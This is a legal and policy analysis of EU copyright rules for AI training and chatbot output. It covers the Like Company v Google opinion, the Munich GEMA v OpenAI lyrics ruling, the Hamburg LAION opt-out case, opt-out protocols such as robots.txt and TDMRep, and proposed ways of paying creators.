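A user later asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article in Hungarian. Gemini's answer described a pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. It also mentioned critics who feared for the dolphins and the environment. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that none of these details were in the article. The figures are also inconsistent, since a pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

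Like Company sued Google in Budapest, alleging that Google had used its articles to train Gemini's models and had reproduced them in the chatbot's answers between June 2023 and May 2024. Like Company relied on the press publishers' right in Article 15 of the 2019 directive and, according to Rijo, confirmed at the hearing that it claimed no copyright in the articles. The Hungarian court sent four questions to the Court of Justice, two about training and two about answers.

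Szpunar advised the Court to declare the training questions inadmissible as hypothetical, because the answers would make no difference to the dispute in Budapest. Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Even if it had, the press publishers' right covers only online uses, and in his view training is not one. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in Lake Balaton* (2025) had also called the connection between the training question and the facts spurious at best, eighteen months earlier.

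He answered the questions anyway, for completeness, and attached conditions to his general rule. Developers must respect opt-outs and may not get around technical protection. They also may not collect works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries (unauthorised online collections of books and papers), according to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026). This supports the view that a work on a pirate site is not lawfully accessible just because anyone can open the page. The word "obviously" leaves some difficult cases, such as a fan site that posts lyrics without permission but looks nothing like a shadow library.

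### Where Szpunar draws the line at chatbot answers

The Advocate General wanted the Court to concentrate on the other two questions, about answers that a chatbot builds from articles it has just retrieved. This *is* an online use, so the press publishers' right can apply. The right protects the article's form of expression and leaves the news itself free. He identified two situations in which the chatbot's copying falls within the publisher's reproduction right, as the Court of Justice of the European Union summarises:

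- The chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall or a technical block on scraping.
- The answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to open the original.

A chatbot may therefore tell a user who scored in a football match and when, but it risks infringing copyright if it retells the match in the reporter's own imagery and sequence. According to Rijo, paraphrasing does not by itself make an answer lawful. If a publisher's wording is systematically recognisable in answers to relevant questions, the chatbot generally also infringes the separate right to make the article available to the public.

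The provider is responsible if such uses are inherent to its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. The Advocate General rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave their articles open implicitly consent to this reuse. But he thought the dolphin summary probably did not infringe Like Company's right, which is unsurprising because Gemini had made up much of it.

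The Advocate General believed that these rules would leave publishers in a strong bargaining position, because chatbots need news articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel disagrees and has the better argument, at least about Google. Google uses the same bots for its search engine and its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may disappear from search results, as the Advocate General himself noted when he rejected the argument about implied consent. Even a publisher with a clear right to refuse may therefore be unable to use it, because it would lose too many readers.

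### What the opinion is worth

An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court, but AFP's *La justice européenne appelée à trancher sur les atteintes à la presse* (2026) reports that the judges usually follow it. AFP expected a judgment within about six months, or by roughly May 2027. The judges have begun deliberating but have not yet ruled.

If the Court follows the Advocate General's advice, it could leave the training question unanswered. If the judges accept that the questions are hypothetical, they will declare them inadmissible and need not interpret Article 4. His reading would then remain an adviser's opinion, which national judges could find persuasive or ignore. A Google spokesperson told AFP that the Advocate General had recognised that EU law allows training on publicly accessible information. That fairly describes his general rule, but the Court has not adopted it.

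There is some reason to wait, since a case without evidence of training is a poor basis for deciding how the whole industry may train. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, warned in its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which mostly non-European multinationals sell AI as a service, while creators still lack a say and a fair share of the income.

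### GEMA v OpenAI

The Munich case had that evidence. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, GEMA sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken", which it said OpenAI had used to train GPT-4 and GPT-4o without a licence. It argued that the models had memorised the lyrics and that ChatGPT repeated large parts of them word for word in response to simple requests. On 11 November 2025 the court essentially upheld GEMA's claims against two OpenAI companies, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

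OpenAI accepted that its models could unintentionally repeat training material. According to *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025), by the Swiss music collecting society SUISA, OpenAI argued that the models are designed to learn patterns and statistical correlations. It also argued that their output depends on the user's prompt and does not come directly from stored data. This was close to claiming that the models only do text and data mining.

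The court disagreed. It held that the models contained the lyrics, because users could get them back out, and that both the stored lyrics and the models' answers were reproductions. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* explains that the court also refused to blame the users, because their prompts were simple and OpenAI had chosen the training data, trained the models and was responsible for their architecture. The result might have been different if users had pasted in half a lyric and asked for the rest.

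The court held that the mining exception covered the copies OpenAI made while creating its training data, but not the training of the model itself, according to Meese (2025) in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*. Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* says the court excluded training because the models permanently memorise the lyrics, which goes beyond transient analysis. In the LAION case, Hamburg courts also applied the mining exceptions to the assembly of a training dataset.

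The scope of the judgment is disputed. The court objected to permanent memorisation, and the case concerned nine songs that the models could recite, so its reasoning is difficult to extend to a work that a model has processed but cannot reproduce. Both Norton Rose Fulbright and Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* (2025) describe the judgment as a ruling that training on protected works without a licence infringes copyright, which is broader than the reasoning supports.

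The court ordered OpenAI to stop keeping the lyrics in its models and to stop reproducing them in answers, so filtering the answers would not be enough to comply. OpenAI must also pay damages and disclose which data it used for training and how much it earned from the model. The court dismissed one claim, that ChatGPT's misattribution of altered lyrics violated personality rights.

The judgment is not final. HLC's case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. Grünecker notes that the lower court saw no need to refer questions to the Court of Justice. The appeal court could still do so, and its questions would be much harder to dismiss as hypothetical than those from Budapest, because GEMA relies on copyright itself and the lower court found that the models contained the lyrics.

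### A model that can recite a song and one that cannot

Suppose a company lawfully copies a song's lyrics from an open website, where the rights holder has not opted out, and uses them to train two models. The first model reproduces the full lyrics when prompted for them. The second can summarize the song, describe its rhyme scheme and write a new verse in a similar mood, but no prompt makes it reproduce the lyrics.

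Both models are trained on the same dataset, which the Munich court and the Advocate General would both let the company assemble. The case for applying the exception is strongest for the second model, because it has kept only information about the song. Its training is therefore lawful under the Advocate General's general rule, and also under the Munich judgment if the problem there was memorisation. Only the broader reading of that judgment would require a licence.

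The first model's recitation of the lyrics infringes copyright under the Munich judgment. If the Advocate General's test for chatbot answers applies to lyrics as well as press articles, the recitation would probably fail that test too, because a user who has the full text no longer needs the original. The company could block the recitation with a filter, but under the Munich reasoning the model's weights would still contain a copy that the exception does not cover, so the company would need a licence or a new model.

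This rule is awkward for developers. The company made the same copies for the same purpose in both cases, and learned only after training which model had memorised the song. It can test a finished model with thousands of prompts, but failing to extract the lyrics does not prove that they are absent. Many cases also fall in between. One model might produce two lines of the chorus, while another might complete the song only when the user supplies most of it. The second user bears more of the responsibility for the output. Yet if the infringement lies in what the weights contain, the length of the prompt seems irrelevant.

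Rights holders would not benefit equally either. A hit song appears on hundreds of websites, so it recurs in the training data and a model is more likely to memorise it. An obscure songwriter's work may have been used to train the same model without being memorised, leaving her nothing in the model to show a court.

### What follows for the fifteen states

If the Court adopts the Advocate General's reading of Article 4, new legislation would be needed to require payment for training on works that have not been opted out. Recital 17 discourages member states from adding their own compensation.

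If the Court rejects that reading, much training already needs a licence, whether or not the rights holder opted out. The research exception would still apply, and works whose copyright has expired would stay free to use. The states' demand for payment would depend mainly on enforcement and proof. AI companies might then be the ones pressing for legislation, since few of them could negotiate with every author on the web.

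The Court could also take a position closer to the Munich court's and require a licence only where a model has memorised a work. That rule would give writers of famous songs more bargaining power without new legislation, but most photographers and bloggers would still need a new law to get paid.

If the Court declares the training questions inadmissible, governments will have no binding answer when they discuss a possible bill. They would have to wait for another case, perhaps GEMA's, to get one. This strengthens the fifteen states' argument for legislating soon, but it does little to settle what the law should contain. A government that wants to confirm the exception for AI training has as much reason to end the uncertainty as one that wants to abolish the exception.

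## How rights holders opt out, and where the opt-out fails

If Article 4 covers AI training, rights holders must opt out before they can refuse it or charge for it. The 2019 directive leaves the method largely open. Courts in Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark disagree on how easily software must be able to read an opt-out. An opt-out on one website also does not reliably protect a copy of the same picture on another.

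### What makes an opt-out valid

Article 4(3) requires an express reservation, made by the rights holder, in an appropriate manner.

An opt-out must be express, so it cannot be implied. A photographer who has never licensed her work, for example, has not opted out by that fact alone. The common footer "all rights reserved" is harder to judge. Read literally, it reserves everything, but it does not mention mining, and website owners were using it long before anyone mined the web.

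Only someone who holds the rights can reserve them. A novelist who has transferred her exclusive rights to a publisher may need the publisher to opt out. A social network usually has only a licence to display its users' pictures, so a ban on scraping in its terms may protect the network without reserving the users' rights.

Most of the litigation concerns how rights holders must express the opt-out. Under recital 18, an opt-out for content publicly available online must use machine-readable means, but these include a website's terms and conditions. Because lawyers usually write those terms for people to read, a rights holder can cite the recital to argue that ordinary prose is enough, while an AI company can cite it to argue that prose counts only if software can process it. Section 44b of Germany's Copyright Act, which implements the rule, requires opt-outs for online works to be machine-readable.

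The directive has no rule on when rights holders must reserve their rights. The most natural reading is that the reservation must exist when someone makes the copy, since that is when the exception applies or does not.

### Ways to signal an opt-out

The most familiar signal is robots.txt, a plain text file at the root of a website. A compliant crawler fetches this file first, looks for rules that name it, and skips the pages they disallow. A site can exclude OpenAI's training crawler from all its pages with two lines, "User-agent: GPTBot" and "Disallow: /".

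Nothing forces a crawler to obey robots.txt. The file also lists only which pages a crawler should avoid, not how it may use the others. A newspaper that wants to appear in search results but stay out of training data therefore depends on each company using different crawler names for search and training, and it has to keep up with new names. A rule that blocks every crawler avoids the need to track names but also blocks search engines.

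Several newer schemes are meant to fix this. In September 2025 Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web traffic, launched an extension of robots.txt with separate settings for AI training, use in AI answers, and search. Three months later a group supported mainly by American online publishers released Really Simple Licensing, which directs crawlers to a licence file that can include a price. *LAION Round 2* (2025), an analysis by Open Future, a think tank that works on open access to knowledge, describes both.

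An operator can also attach a reservation to individual pages, either in the page's code or in the header, the technical information that a server sends before the page. In the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), which works this way, the value "1" means that the owner has reserved mining rights, and a crawler can follow a link to the owner's licensing terms. French publishers developed TDMRep through a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium, but CCIA's *Copyright & AI* (2026) points out that it is not one of the consortium's standards. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, dislikes the protocol.

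Photographers can put the reservation inside the image file. The IPTC PLUS metadata scheme adds a field for data mining alongside those for the caption and the creator's name. C2PA, a standard for recording where a file came from and who edited it, can also carry an opt-out. Software has to download the file before it can read either opt-out.

Many sites prohibit text and data mining in their terms. This costs nothing and lets the owner word the prohibition precisely, but a crawler has to find the terms, interpret them and work out which pages they cover.

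Rights holders can also list their works in a registry, which developers check their datasets against before training. A list of titles would be of little use for pictures, so an image registry needs fingerprints, which are short codes that software computes from a picture and that stay similar when someone resizes it. The TDM·AI protocol ties reservations to such codes.

Robots.txt, page headers and website terms apply to a web address. They are easy to check, since one file can cover a million pages, but they do not cover copies elsewhere, and the person who controls the address may not own the rights. Registry entries apply to the work wherever it appears. A mark inside a file travels with the file, but is lost when someone takes a screenshot or a website strips the metadata to save space.

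### The LAION case

LAION is a non-profit association that compiles open datasets for AI. Its best-known dataset contains over 5.85 billion pairs of images and descriptions from publicly accessible websites, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V.* According to the law firm Freshfields, LAION downloaded a picture by the German stock photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website in 2021. It then ran the picture through an already trained model to check whether the description matched.

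The agency's terms of service and its website's source code contained a clause in ordinary language against using "automated programs" to scrape or download. Kneschke argued that this clause was a valid opt-out. The copying at issue took place before any training, when LAION was checking captions for its dataset, although the title of Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* suggests a ruling on training.

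The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024. It found that LAION was a research organisation mining for scientific purposes, so the research exception applied and the opt-out made no difference. But the judges added that LAION could probably not have relied on the general exception. They thought the agency's clause might well be machine-readable, since large language models can process unstructured text. They saw support in the AI Act, which expects developers to use state-of-the-art technology to find reservations. The argument is appealing because a company that builds software to understand prose can hardly claim that it has no way to detect a written prohibition.

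Kneschke appealed and lost again on 10 December 2025, as Technology's Legal Edge (2025) reports. The Hamburg Higher Regional Court held that both exceptions covered the copying. It agreed with the lower court that the research exception protected LAION as a non-commercial association whose purpose is AI research, according to Hogan Lovells' summary of the decision. But it disagreed with the lower court about the opt-out.

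The appeal judges accepted that the agency's reservation could in principle benefit Kneschke, as the law firm Grünecker notes, which matters to anyone who sells through an intermediary. But they held that a reservation is machine-readable only if software can both capture the text and interpret it well enough to leave the content alone without human help. They relied largely on the explanatory memorandum to the German law, which aims to keep mining automatic, and on the technology of late 2021, when LAION made its copy. The agency's clause also never mentioned text and data mining, so a crawler would have had to infer that "automated programs" covered it.

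ECIJA's *Germany*, another law firm's summary, says that the user generally has to show that there was no reservation, while a rights holder who relies on one has to show that it was machine-readable at the time. It also says the court found that LAION's copying passed the three-step test, partly because being able to opt out balances the two sides' interests. That reasoning is awkward in a case where the rights holder's side had tried to opt out and failed, because opt-outs do less to justify the exception if they rarely work in practice.

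Open Future doubts that a court would decide the same way about a copy made in 2025, and it is probably right about clauses that expressly reserve text and data mining. A language model can interpret these clauses reliably, and a crawler needs to read a site's terms only once to cover all its pages. Vaguer clauses would still be a problem because their scope is unclear. Two models could give different answers about whether "no automated programs" applies to search engines, universities and AI companies alike.

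The appeal court allowed a further appeal because the questions are of fundamental importance, as heise online's *AI Training* explains. Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending at the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. That court will review only questions of law. It could uphold the result on the research exception alone and leave the opt-out undecided, because either exception is enough for LAION to win. If it needs to decide what "machine-readable" means, it would normally have to ask the Court of Justice first.

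### Amsterdam and Copenhagen

Two other courts have ruled on the form of an opt-out, in cases that did not involve AI training. In late 2024 the Amsterdam District Court held in *DPG Media v HowardsHome* that Article 4(3) does not require a particular technical standard, but that automated systems must be able to detect and process the reservation in practice. The Hamburg appeal court took a similar view.

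In October 2025 the Danish Maritime and Commercial Court was more generous to rights holders, accepting a ban on scraping or data mining stated on the owner's public privacy or data policy page. Open Future reads this as treating anything publicly online as machine-readable. If that is the test, the word "machine-readable" adds almost nothing, because software can open every web page. The ruling is easier to defend on the wording of Article 4(3), which gives machine-readable means only as an example of an appropriate manner of opting out.

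A publisher with readers in all three countries would be wise to use both robots.txt and a written clause that names text and data mining. An AI company has to assume that a clause with no legal effect in Hamburg may have legal effect in Copenhagen. The Court of Justice could remove this difference by interpreting existing law, but it is unlikely to do so in *Like Company*.

### The AI Act, the code of practice and the list of protocols

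Since August 2025, the AI Act has required model providers to have a policy for respecting opt-outs, and the Commission can fine a provider whose policy is inadequate. The Act does not define a valid opt-out. It also gives rights holders no new claim for damages, so a photographer whose opt-out is ignored still has to sue for copyright infringement.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its copyright chapter commits signatories to draw up a copyright policy, not to bypass paywalls when crawling, and to exclude websites that courts or authorities have recognised as persistent infringers. Signatories also promise to take steps against infringing outputs and to give rights holders a contact point for complaints. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety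 and security, but both remain bound by the Act.

Signatories commit to follow opt-outs expressed through robots.txt. They also commit to follow other opt-out protocols that standards organisations have adopted, or that are technically feasible, widely used and "generally agreed" through discussions at EU level. CCIA explains that the "generally agreed" wording is the basis for the Commission's attempt to draw up a list of protocols.

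The Commission was already consulting on the list in December 2025 and hoped to reach agreement after two workshops in 2026. Participants disagreed widely at the first, in June, and the Commission postponed the second. By 2 September, when CCIA published its account, the Commission had looked at seven solutions and agreed on none. Two of them, TDMRep and a protocol from the Creator Assertions Working Group, were receiving particular attention. The protocol puts statements about training into a file's metadata.

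CCIA considers none of the seven fit for purpose. It also complains that the Commission excluded technology industry associations from the workshops, leaving AI developers underrepresented. CCIA had an interest in attending, so its account is partisan. Still, if the companies that must follow a protocol had little part in choosing it, they can easily deny that it was "generally agreed".

A finished list would show which signals signatories have promised to follow, but it would not settle which opt-outs are valid, because only courts can decide what is "appropriate" under Article 4(3). A developer could follow every protocol on the list and still infringe copyright by ignoring a clause that a Danish court would accept as an opt-out.

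The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, could also provide an answer. Signatories would have to follow a standard it adopts, whether or not the Commission finishes its list. An IETF working group is trying to define a shared vocabulary for preferences about AI and a way to express them in robots.txt. By December 2025 its draft defined only two terms, "Foundation Model Production" and "Search", and the group was not close to consensus on either. Paul Keller, who wrote the Open Future analysis and is an editor of the draft, says the work had largely stalled since that summer.

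The vocabulary of opt-outs matters because EU law defines text and data mining so broadly that a rights holder who reserves it may also block uses they welcome, such as academic search tools run by companies. Rights holders who want to reserve only AI training need a narrower term that every crawler handles in the same way.

### How many sites opt out, and how many crawlers comply

*How many news websites block AI crawlers?* (Fletcher, 2024), a Reuters Institute study, examined the robots.txt files of the most widely used news websites in ten countries. By the end of 2023, 48% of them blocked OpenAI's crawlers and 24% blocked Google's AI crawler. The share blocking OpenAI ranged from 79% in the United States to 20% in Poland and Mexico. The share blocking Google was 60% in Germany but 7% in Poland and Spain. Germany, Poland and Spain all supported the November note, though their publishers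 had used the existing opt-out at very different rates.

A broader audit suggests that news sites are not typical. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tracked robots.txt files and terms of service over time for 14,000 web domains whose pages appear in three large training datasets. In one of these datasets, C4, robots.txt fully restricted about 5% of all the text by 2024, but 28% of the text from the most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

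The Hamburg case matters because opt-outs covered about 5% of C4 if only signals like robots.txt count, but may have covered about 45% if ordinary terms count as well. Valid opt-outs probably covered less than that, because many of those terms ban crawling in general without mentioning mining, and many come from platforms that do not own their users' work.

Robert Staats, a board member of the German collecting society VG WORT, writes in a personal capacity that rights holders already opt out in many cases, and he expects this to become routine in most creative fields. The audit's trend supports his view for large publishers, but individual artists are in a worse position. Liu, Luo, Shan and colleagues (2024) surveyed 203 professional artists for *Somesite I Used To Crawl* and found strong demand for tools such as robots.txt, but many did not know about them or could not change the settings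 on the platforms that hosted their work.

There is less evidence on compliance. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock, Luo and colleagues studied 130 self-identified bots using 40 days of their university's web logs. They changed the robots.txt file in stages to see how the bots reacted. Bots were less likely to follow stricter rules, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file.

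This is good evidence that a website cannot rely on robots.txt alone, but weaker evidence of copyright infringement in the EU. The logs came from one American university, AI search crawlers do not necessarily collect training data, and the study preceded the code of practice. A scraper that poses as an ordinary browser is also hard to trace to any company. In their May note, eight states quoted Parliament's complaint about ignored opt-outs but added no figures of their own.

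### One photograph in three places

Suppose a photographer has published a picture on her own website, a stock agency offers it to customers, and an admirer has posted it on a fan page without asking her. In 2024 an AI company copied the picture from all three sites and trained an image model on it. In 2026 she opts out on her own website, with a robots.txt rule for every AI crawler she knows of and a clause reserving text and data mining rights.

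From then on, her own website is fairly safe in law. Even the Hamburg appeal court would probably accept her file as an opt-out for the crawlers it names. For any crawler she forgot to name, she has to rely on the written clause, whose effect may depend on which court hears the case.

If Article 4 covers training and she had not reserved her rights when the company copied the picture for its 2024 model, that copying was lawful. A later opt-out does not make it unlawful or remove anything from the model. If the model has memorised the picture, she could argue, following the Munich court, that its weights contain a copy that the exception never covered. But memorisation is unlikely for an ordinary stock photograph that appears on only three websites.

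The company may want to train a new model on its old dataset. It would say that it downloaded the picture before she opted out and may keep it for as long as mining requires. She would reply that the new training run makes new copies, each of which must meet the conditions of Article 4 when the company makes it. Her argument seems better, since the exception applies to acts of copying and not to companies that once qualified for it. But the directive does not require the company to revisit her website, and if it doesn't, it will not see her opt-out.

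If the agency has posted a valid reservation on its website, the photographer benefits from it, as in the LAION appeal. If it has posted nothing, she could argue that the opt-out on her own site covers the work everywhere, because Article 4(3) refers to the use of works, not to web addresses. But a crawler on the agency's site has no practical way to discover her opt-out, so a court that requires software to be able to act on the reservation would probably reject her argument. Her best course is to ask the agency to opt out, or to check whether her contract already lets the agency sell the picture for training.

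The owner of the fan page has no rights in the picture, so he can neither reserve them nor give them away. His silence is not consent, but the exception does not require any. The photographer has to argue either that the company lacked lawful access because the copy was unauthorised, or that her reservation still applies to that copy. The Advocate General's exclusion of obviously illegal sources may not cover an amateur fan page. She would have a better case, at least against copying after that date, if she had put a reservation in the file's metadata and it had survived the upload.

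### What each side complains about

Rights holders object most that Article 4 requires them, rather than the copier, to act first. For online works, they must opt out in a technical form that no authority has specified. They must also repeat the opt-out wherever they publish, and they cannot easily tell whether anyone has respected it. Some rights holders also cite the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, which forbids countries to make the enjoyment of copyright depend on formalities. Defenders of Article 4 can answer that an author who never opts out still has copyright, subject to one more exception. This answer is reasonable, but it becomes less convincing the more technical steps the law requires.

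AI developers complain that there are too many opt-out signals. CCIA argues that requiring developers to follow unstandardised protocols would fragment the web and raise costs. It objects mainly to metadata inside files, because people can alter it, websites routinely strip it, and it does not reliably identify the real owner. These are valid objections, and they show that a missing mark does not prove the owner's consent. But they are a poor reason to ignore a mark that is present, since few people would forge an opt-out for someone else's photograph.

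Open-knowledge groups share complaints with both sides. Creative Commons complains about ignored opt-out signals, but also says that people who want to comply find it hard to establish a work's copyright status and follow the available mechanisms. It worries about public-interest research and AI projects, which have less legal support than companies like Google. Open Future warns that without open standards, opt-outs could give rise to a new layer of intermediaries who charge for each crawl or click, and make paid access to the open web normal. A news publisher might consider that a functioning market, but it would mostly be a loss for people who publish in order to be read.

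### A standard, a registry or prior permission

All three camps say they want a common standard but disagree about who should set it. CCIA wants bodies such as the IETF to improve established protocols. Biga likewise argues that the opt-out can work only with clear criteria for validity and standardised machine-readable reservations. The Commission can promote a standard through the code of practice without amending the directive. The EU would need legislation to bind every developer and to guarantee that courts accept the standard as sufficient.

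Creative Commons proposes an EU registry of opt-outs alongside a standard. A public body would have to decide who may register a work, how to resolve rival claims, what fingerprint to use, and what absence from the registry means. If owners who have not registered lose the right to opt out, the registry helps developers most, but the objection under the Berne Convention becomes much stronger. A registry that supplements other opt-out signals is fairer to amateurs but gives developers less certainty. Rights holders and developers could set up a voluntary registry now, though a duty to consult it would need a new law.

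Requiring prior permission would reverse the default, so a company could not train on a work unless its owner agreed. This would require an amendment to Article 4 or a separate rule for generative AI. Biga opposes it because developers would need a licence for every piece of content. Biga prefers the opt-out as a compromise, but concedes that any rule shifts gains from one side to the other. The objection is strongest for old forum posts and anonymous pictures, whose owners nobody can find, and much weaker for record companies and newspapers, which already sell licences. How creators would be paid depends on who negotiates for them.

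The table applies the three remedies to the photographer's case.

| Her problem | Common standard | EU registry with fingerprints | Prior permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crawler cannot interpret the terms on her website | Solved if she uses the standard | Solved if she registers the picture | She no longer needs to post anything |
| The agency has posted no reservation | Little help, unless the standard covers marks inside files | Helps if the software recognises the picture | The company needs a licence from her or the agency |
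| A fan page carries the picture | Little help, for the same reason | Helps if the software recognises the picture | The company needs a licence from her |
| The company trained its model before she acted | No help | No help, except before the next training run | No help, unless the new law covers existing models |
| The company ignores her wishes | Easier to show that it had clear notice | Easier to show that it had clear notice | It infringes, but she still has to prove that it copied |

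For pictures and music, a registry would solve more problems than a standard for websites, because copies of these works spread to many websites that the rights holders don't control. A standard might be enough for newspapers, whose articles sit mainly on their own sites. Requiring permission in advance would solve the most problems for photographers, but it would also place the greatest burden on people who want to use works whose owners don't care or can't be found.

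The accounts of the fifteen states' note do not mention support for any of the three. Hesse reports that Weimer wants better enforcement of existing rights. A standard or a registry could help with that, but wanting better enforcement does not mean a government has chosen a method.

Germany was more specific in its separate reply to the Commission's consultation. It wants to make opting out easier and to let rights holders check whether companies respect their opt-outs, according to *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten* (Schwarzkopp, 2026). This suggests that Germany would rather repair the opt-out than require prior permission. Under the German plan, only rights holders who leave their works available for training would share in the new payments. Those who opt out would negotiate their own licences, as Warner Music and Universal Music already have. The harbour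 photographer could then opt out and lose her share of the common fund, even though a company could still lawfully copy her picture from the agency.

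## How creators could be paid, and what each way does to the exception

Article 4 does not entitle anyone to payment. An opt-out gives a rights holder a chance to sell a licence, but an AI company pays only if it wants the work enough to agree a price.

The "appropriate" payment that the fifteen states reportedly want could take at least five forms: individual licences after an opt-out, licences under a rule requiring prior permission, collective licences that also cover non-members, a right to payment for uses the exception allows, or a levy on AI services or their output. Some of these would leave Article 4 unchanged, while others would remove generative AI from its scope.

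### Individual licences after an opt-out

Under current law, the AI company pays whoever holds the rights, which is often a publisher or record company rather than the person who made the work. The rights holder can refuse. Keeping this arrangement leaves Article 4 unchanged.

The best-known deals are in music. Schwarzkopp notes that Warner Music has an agreement with Suno and Universal Music has one with Udio, two AI companies that generate songs from written prompts. Maldonado (2026), in *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe*, a submission for the American think tank ITIF, says developers are also negotiating with news and book publishers. *Update on AI & Copyright?*, a position paper by the German digital industry association Bitkom, argues that licensing is growing partly because of the mining exception.

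This argument has some merit, since rights holders can opt out and then charge for permission. But the two music deals are poor evidence for it, because they settled lawsuits that the record companies had brought in the United States, where Article 4 does not apply. The deals show that companies with large catalogues and good lawyers can get paid, but they give little indication of whether a songwriter who cannot afford to sue could too.

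The Danish presidency's stocktaking paper of December 2025, published by the Council of the EU, found many signs that contracts between rights holders and AI providers remain limited and fragmented. It also reported that legal uncertainty was holding back a licensing market.

A month earlier, Germany's justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, had said that politicians would have to discuss changing the law if licensing did not pick up noticeably, according to Initiative Urheberrecht (2025), an alliance of German authors' and performers' associations. By November 2026 she was proposing a statutory payment, presumably because licensing had not picked up enough for her.

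### Licences under a rule of prior permission

Under this rule, the same companies would pay the same rights holders, but a rights holder who did nothing would be treated as having refused permission. The EU would have to exclude generative AI from Article 4 or repeal the article.

In its 2025 demands, Initiative Urheberrecht asked the EU to limit the mining exceptions to scientific research and to create a new exclusive right for AI training. The first demand goes well beyond AI, since a pharmaceutical company that mines journals for drug interactions would also need a licence. A separate right for generative training would not affect that company. In a later submission to the German parliament, Initiative Urheberrecht asked that both training and operating generative AI require prior permission as a rule, with an additional payment for output.

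Freelens, a German photographers' association, argues that compensation is no solution for creators who do not want their work used to train AI at all, because many AI companies openly aim to replace them. Only a right to refuse would address this objection, and only partly, because photographers who refuse would still have to compete with models trained on other people's pictures.

The obvious difficulty is the number of owners. Biga describes this as a tragedy of the anticommons, in which nobody can use a resource effectively because too many people can each veto its use.

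### Collective licences that cover non-members

A collecting society normally licenses only its members' works. With an extended collective licence, the law lets a representative society include similar works by people who never joined. The AI company pays the society, which must treat non-members equally and pay them too. Non-members can withdraw their works at any time.

Article 12 of the 2019 directive already allows member states to set up such schemes where individual licensing is impractical, but does not oblige them to. Each licence covers use only in the member state that set up the scheme, so a company that wants to train in one country and sell across the EU would prefer a European scheme, which would need new legislation.

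According to the Council of the EU, several member states have authorised collecting societies to conclude extended licences for press publications, but the societies have concluded few so far, and in some cases no society exists to do so.

Article 4 makes this harder, because a collecting society has little to sell if the company may already copy for free. In *Licensing works for AI*, Viveca Still (2026) says that uses clearly covered by an exception obviously need no permission. She asks whether Nordic collecting societies that extend their licences to such uses comply with the EU directive on collective rights management, which requires them to license responsibly.

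If training falls under Article 4, societies can license only the works whose owners have opted out. Non-members among these owners reserved their rights themselves, some because they do not want AI companies to have their work on any terms, so it is awkward to license their works automatically. Extended collective licensing would therefore bring in far more money after a change to prior permission than it can now. It would also make prior permission more practical by giving companies one party to deal with instead of thousands.

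### A right to payment attached to the exception

The EU could instead let companies keep copying without permission but make them pay. Private copying already works this way in much of Europe. People may record music for themselves, manufacturers and importers pay a levy on recording devices, and collecting societies distribute the money.

Creators whose rights usually end up with someone else have the most to gain from this model. German law presumes that people who work on a film grant the producer the rights needed to exploit it, so a licence fee may never reach the editor. BFS's *Stellungnahme Urheber im Bereich Film zur DIW Econ-Studie im Auftrag des BMJV* (2026), a joint statement published by the German film editors' association, therefore calls for a direct claim to payment for film authors, alongside licences. The statement responds to a study the justice ministry commissioned from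 the consultancy DIW Econ, and agrees with it that private copying is an established and reliable way to compensate authors.

Article 4 would still permit copying, but no longer for free, and legislators would have to depart from recital 17, which discourages compensation. They would also have to decide whether to keep the opt-out. If they kept it, a photographer who objects to AI could still withdraw her pictures and give up the payment. If they abolished it, she would be paid but would have no way under Article 4 to refuse the copying.

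The tariff's structure matters as much as its level. A fee per work copied requires records of what the developer copied. A percentage of revenue is simpler, but it raises nothing from a developer that gives its model away, which may be intended. Durantaye, a German copyright scholar, argues that copyright law should encourage people to make datasets freely available. She notes that research projects that do this can already use works without permission or payment.

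### A levy on AI services or their output

A levy is based on what AI companies sell or generate, regardless of what they copied, so Article 4 can stay as it is. Creators cannot refuse the levy's effects because the levy does not regulate the use of their works. A scheme can, however, combine a levy with an opt-out from mining.

Supporters disagree about who should receive the money. Creative Commons wants a general fund, which would give no individual creator a claim. The German government wants collecting societies to distribute the money to rights holders, according to Cornelißen.

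tagesschau's *Bundesregierung will KI-Anbieter zur Kasse bitten* (2026) also attributes the idea of charging for output to the German government. The idea is older than Germany's plan. Staats's *Gesetzliche Regelungsansätze bei KI-Nutzungen urheberrechtlich geschützter Werke*, a paper based on a talk in November 2025, discussed legislation for both training and output. Cornelißen notes that Staats had already outlined a payment that does not depend on whether a work is recognisable in the output. Staats is not a neutral source, because he sits on the board of a collecting society, and collecting societies would administer the new money and deduct their costs from it.

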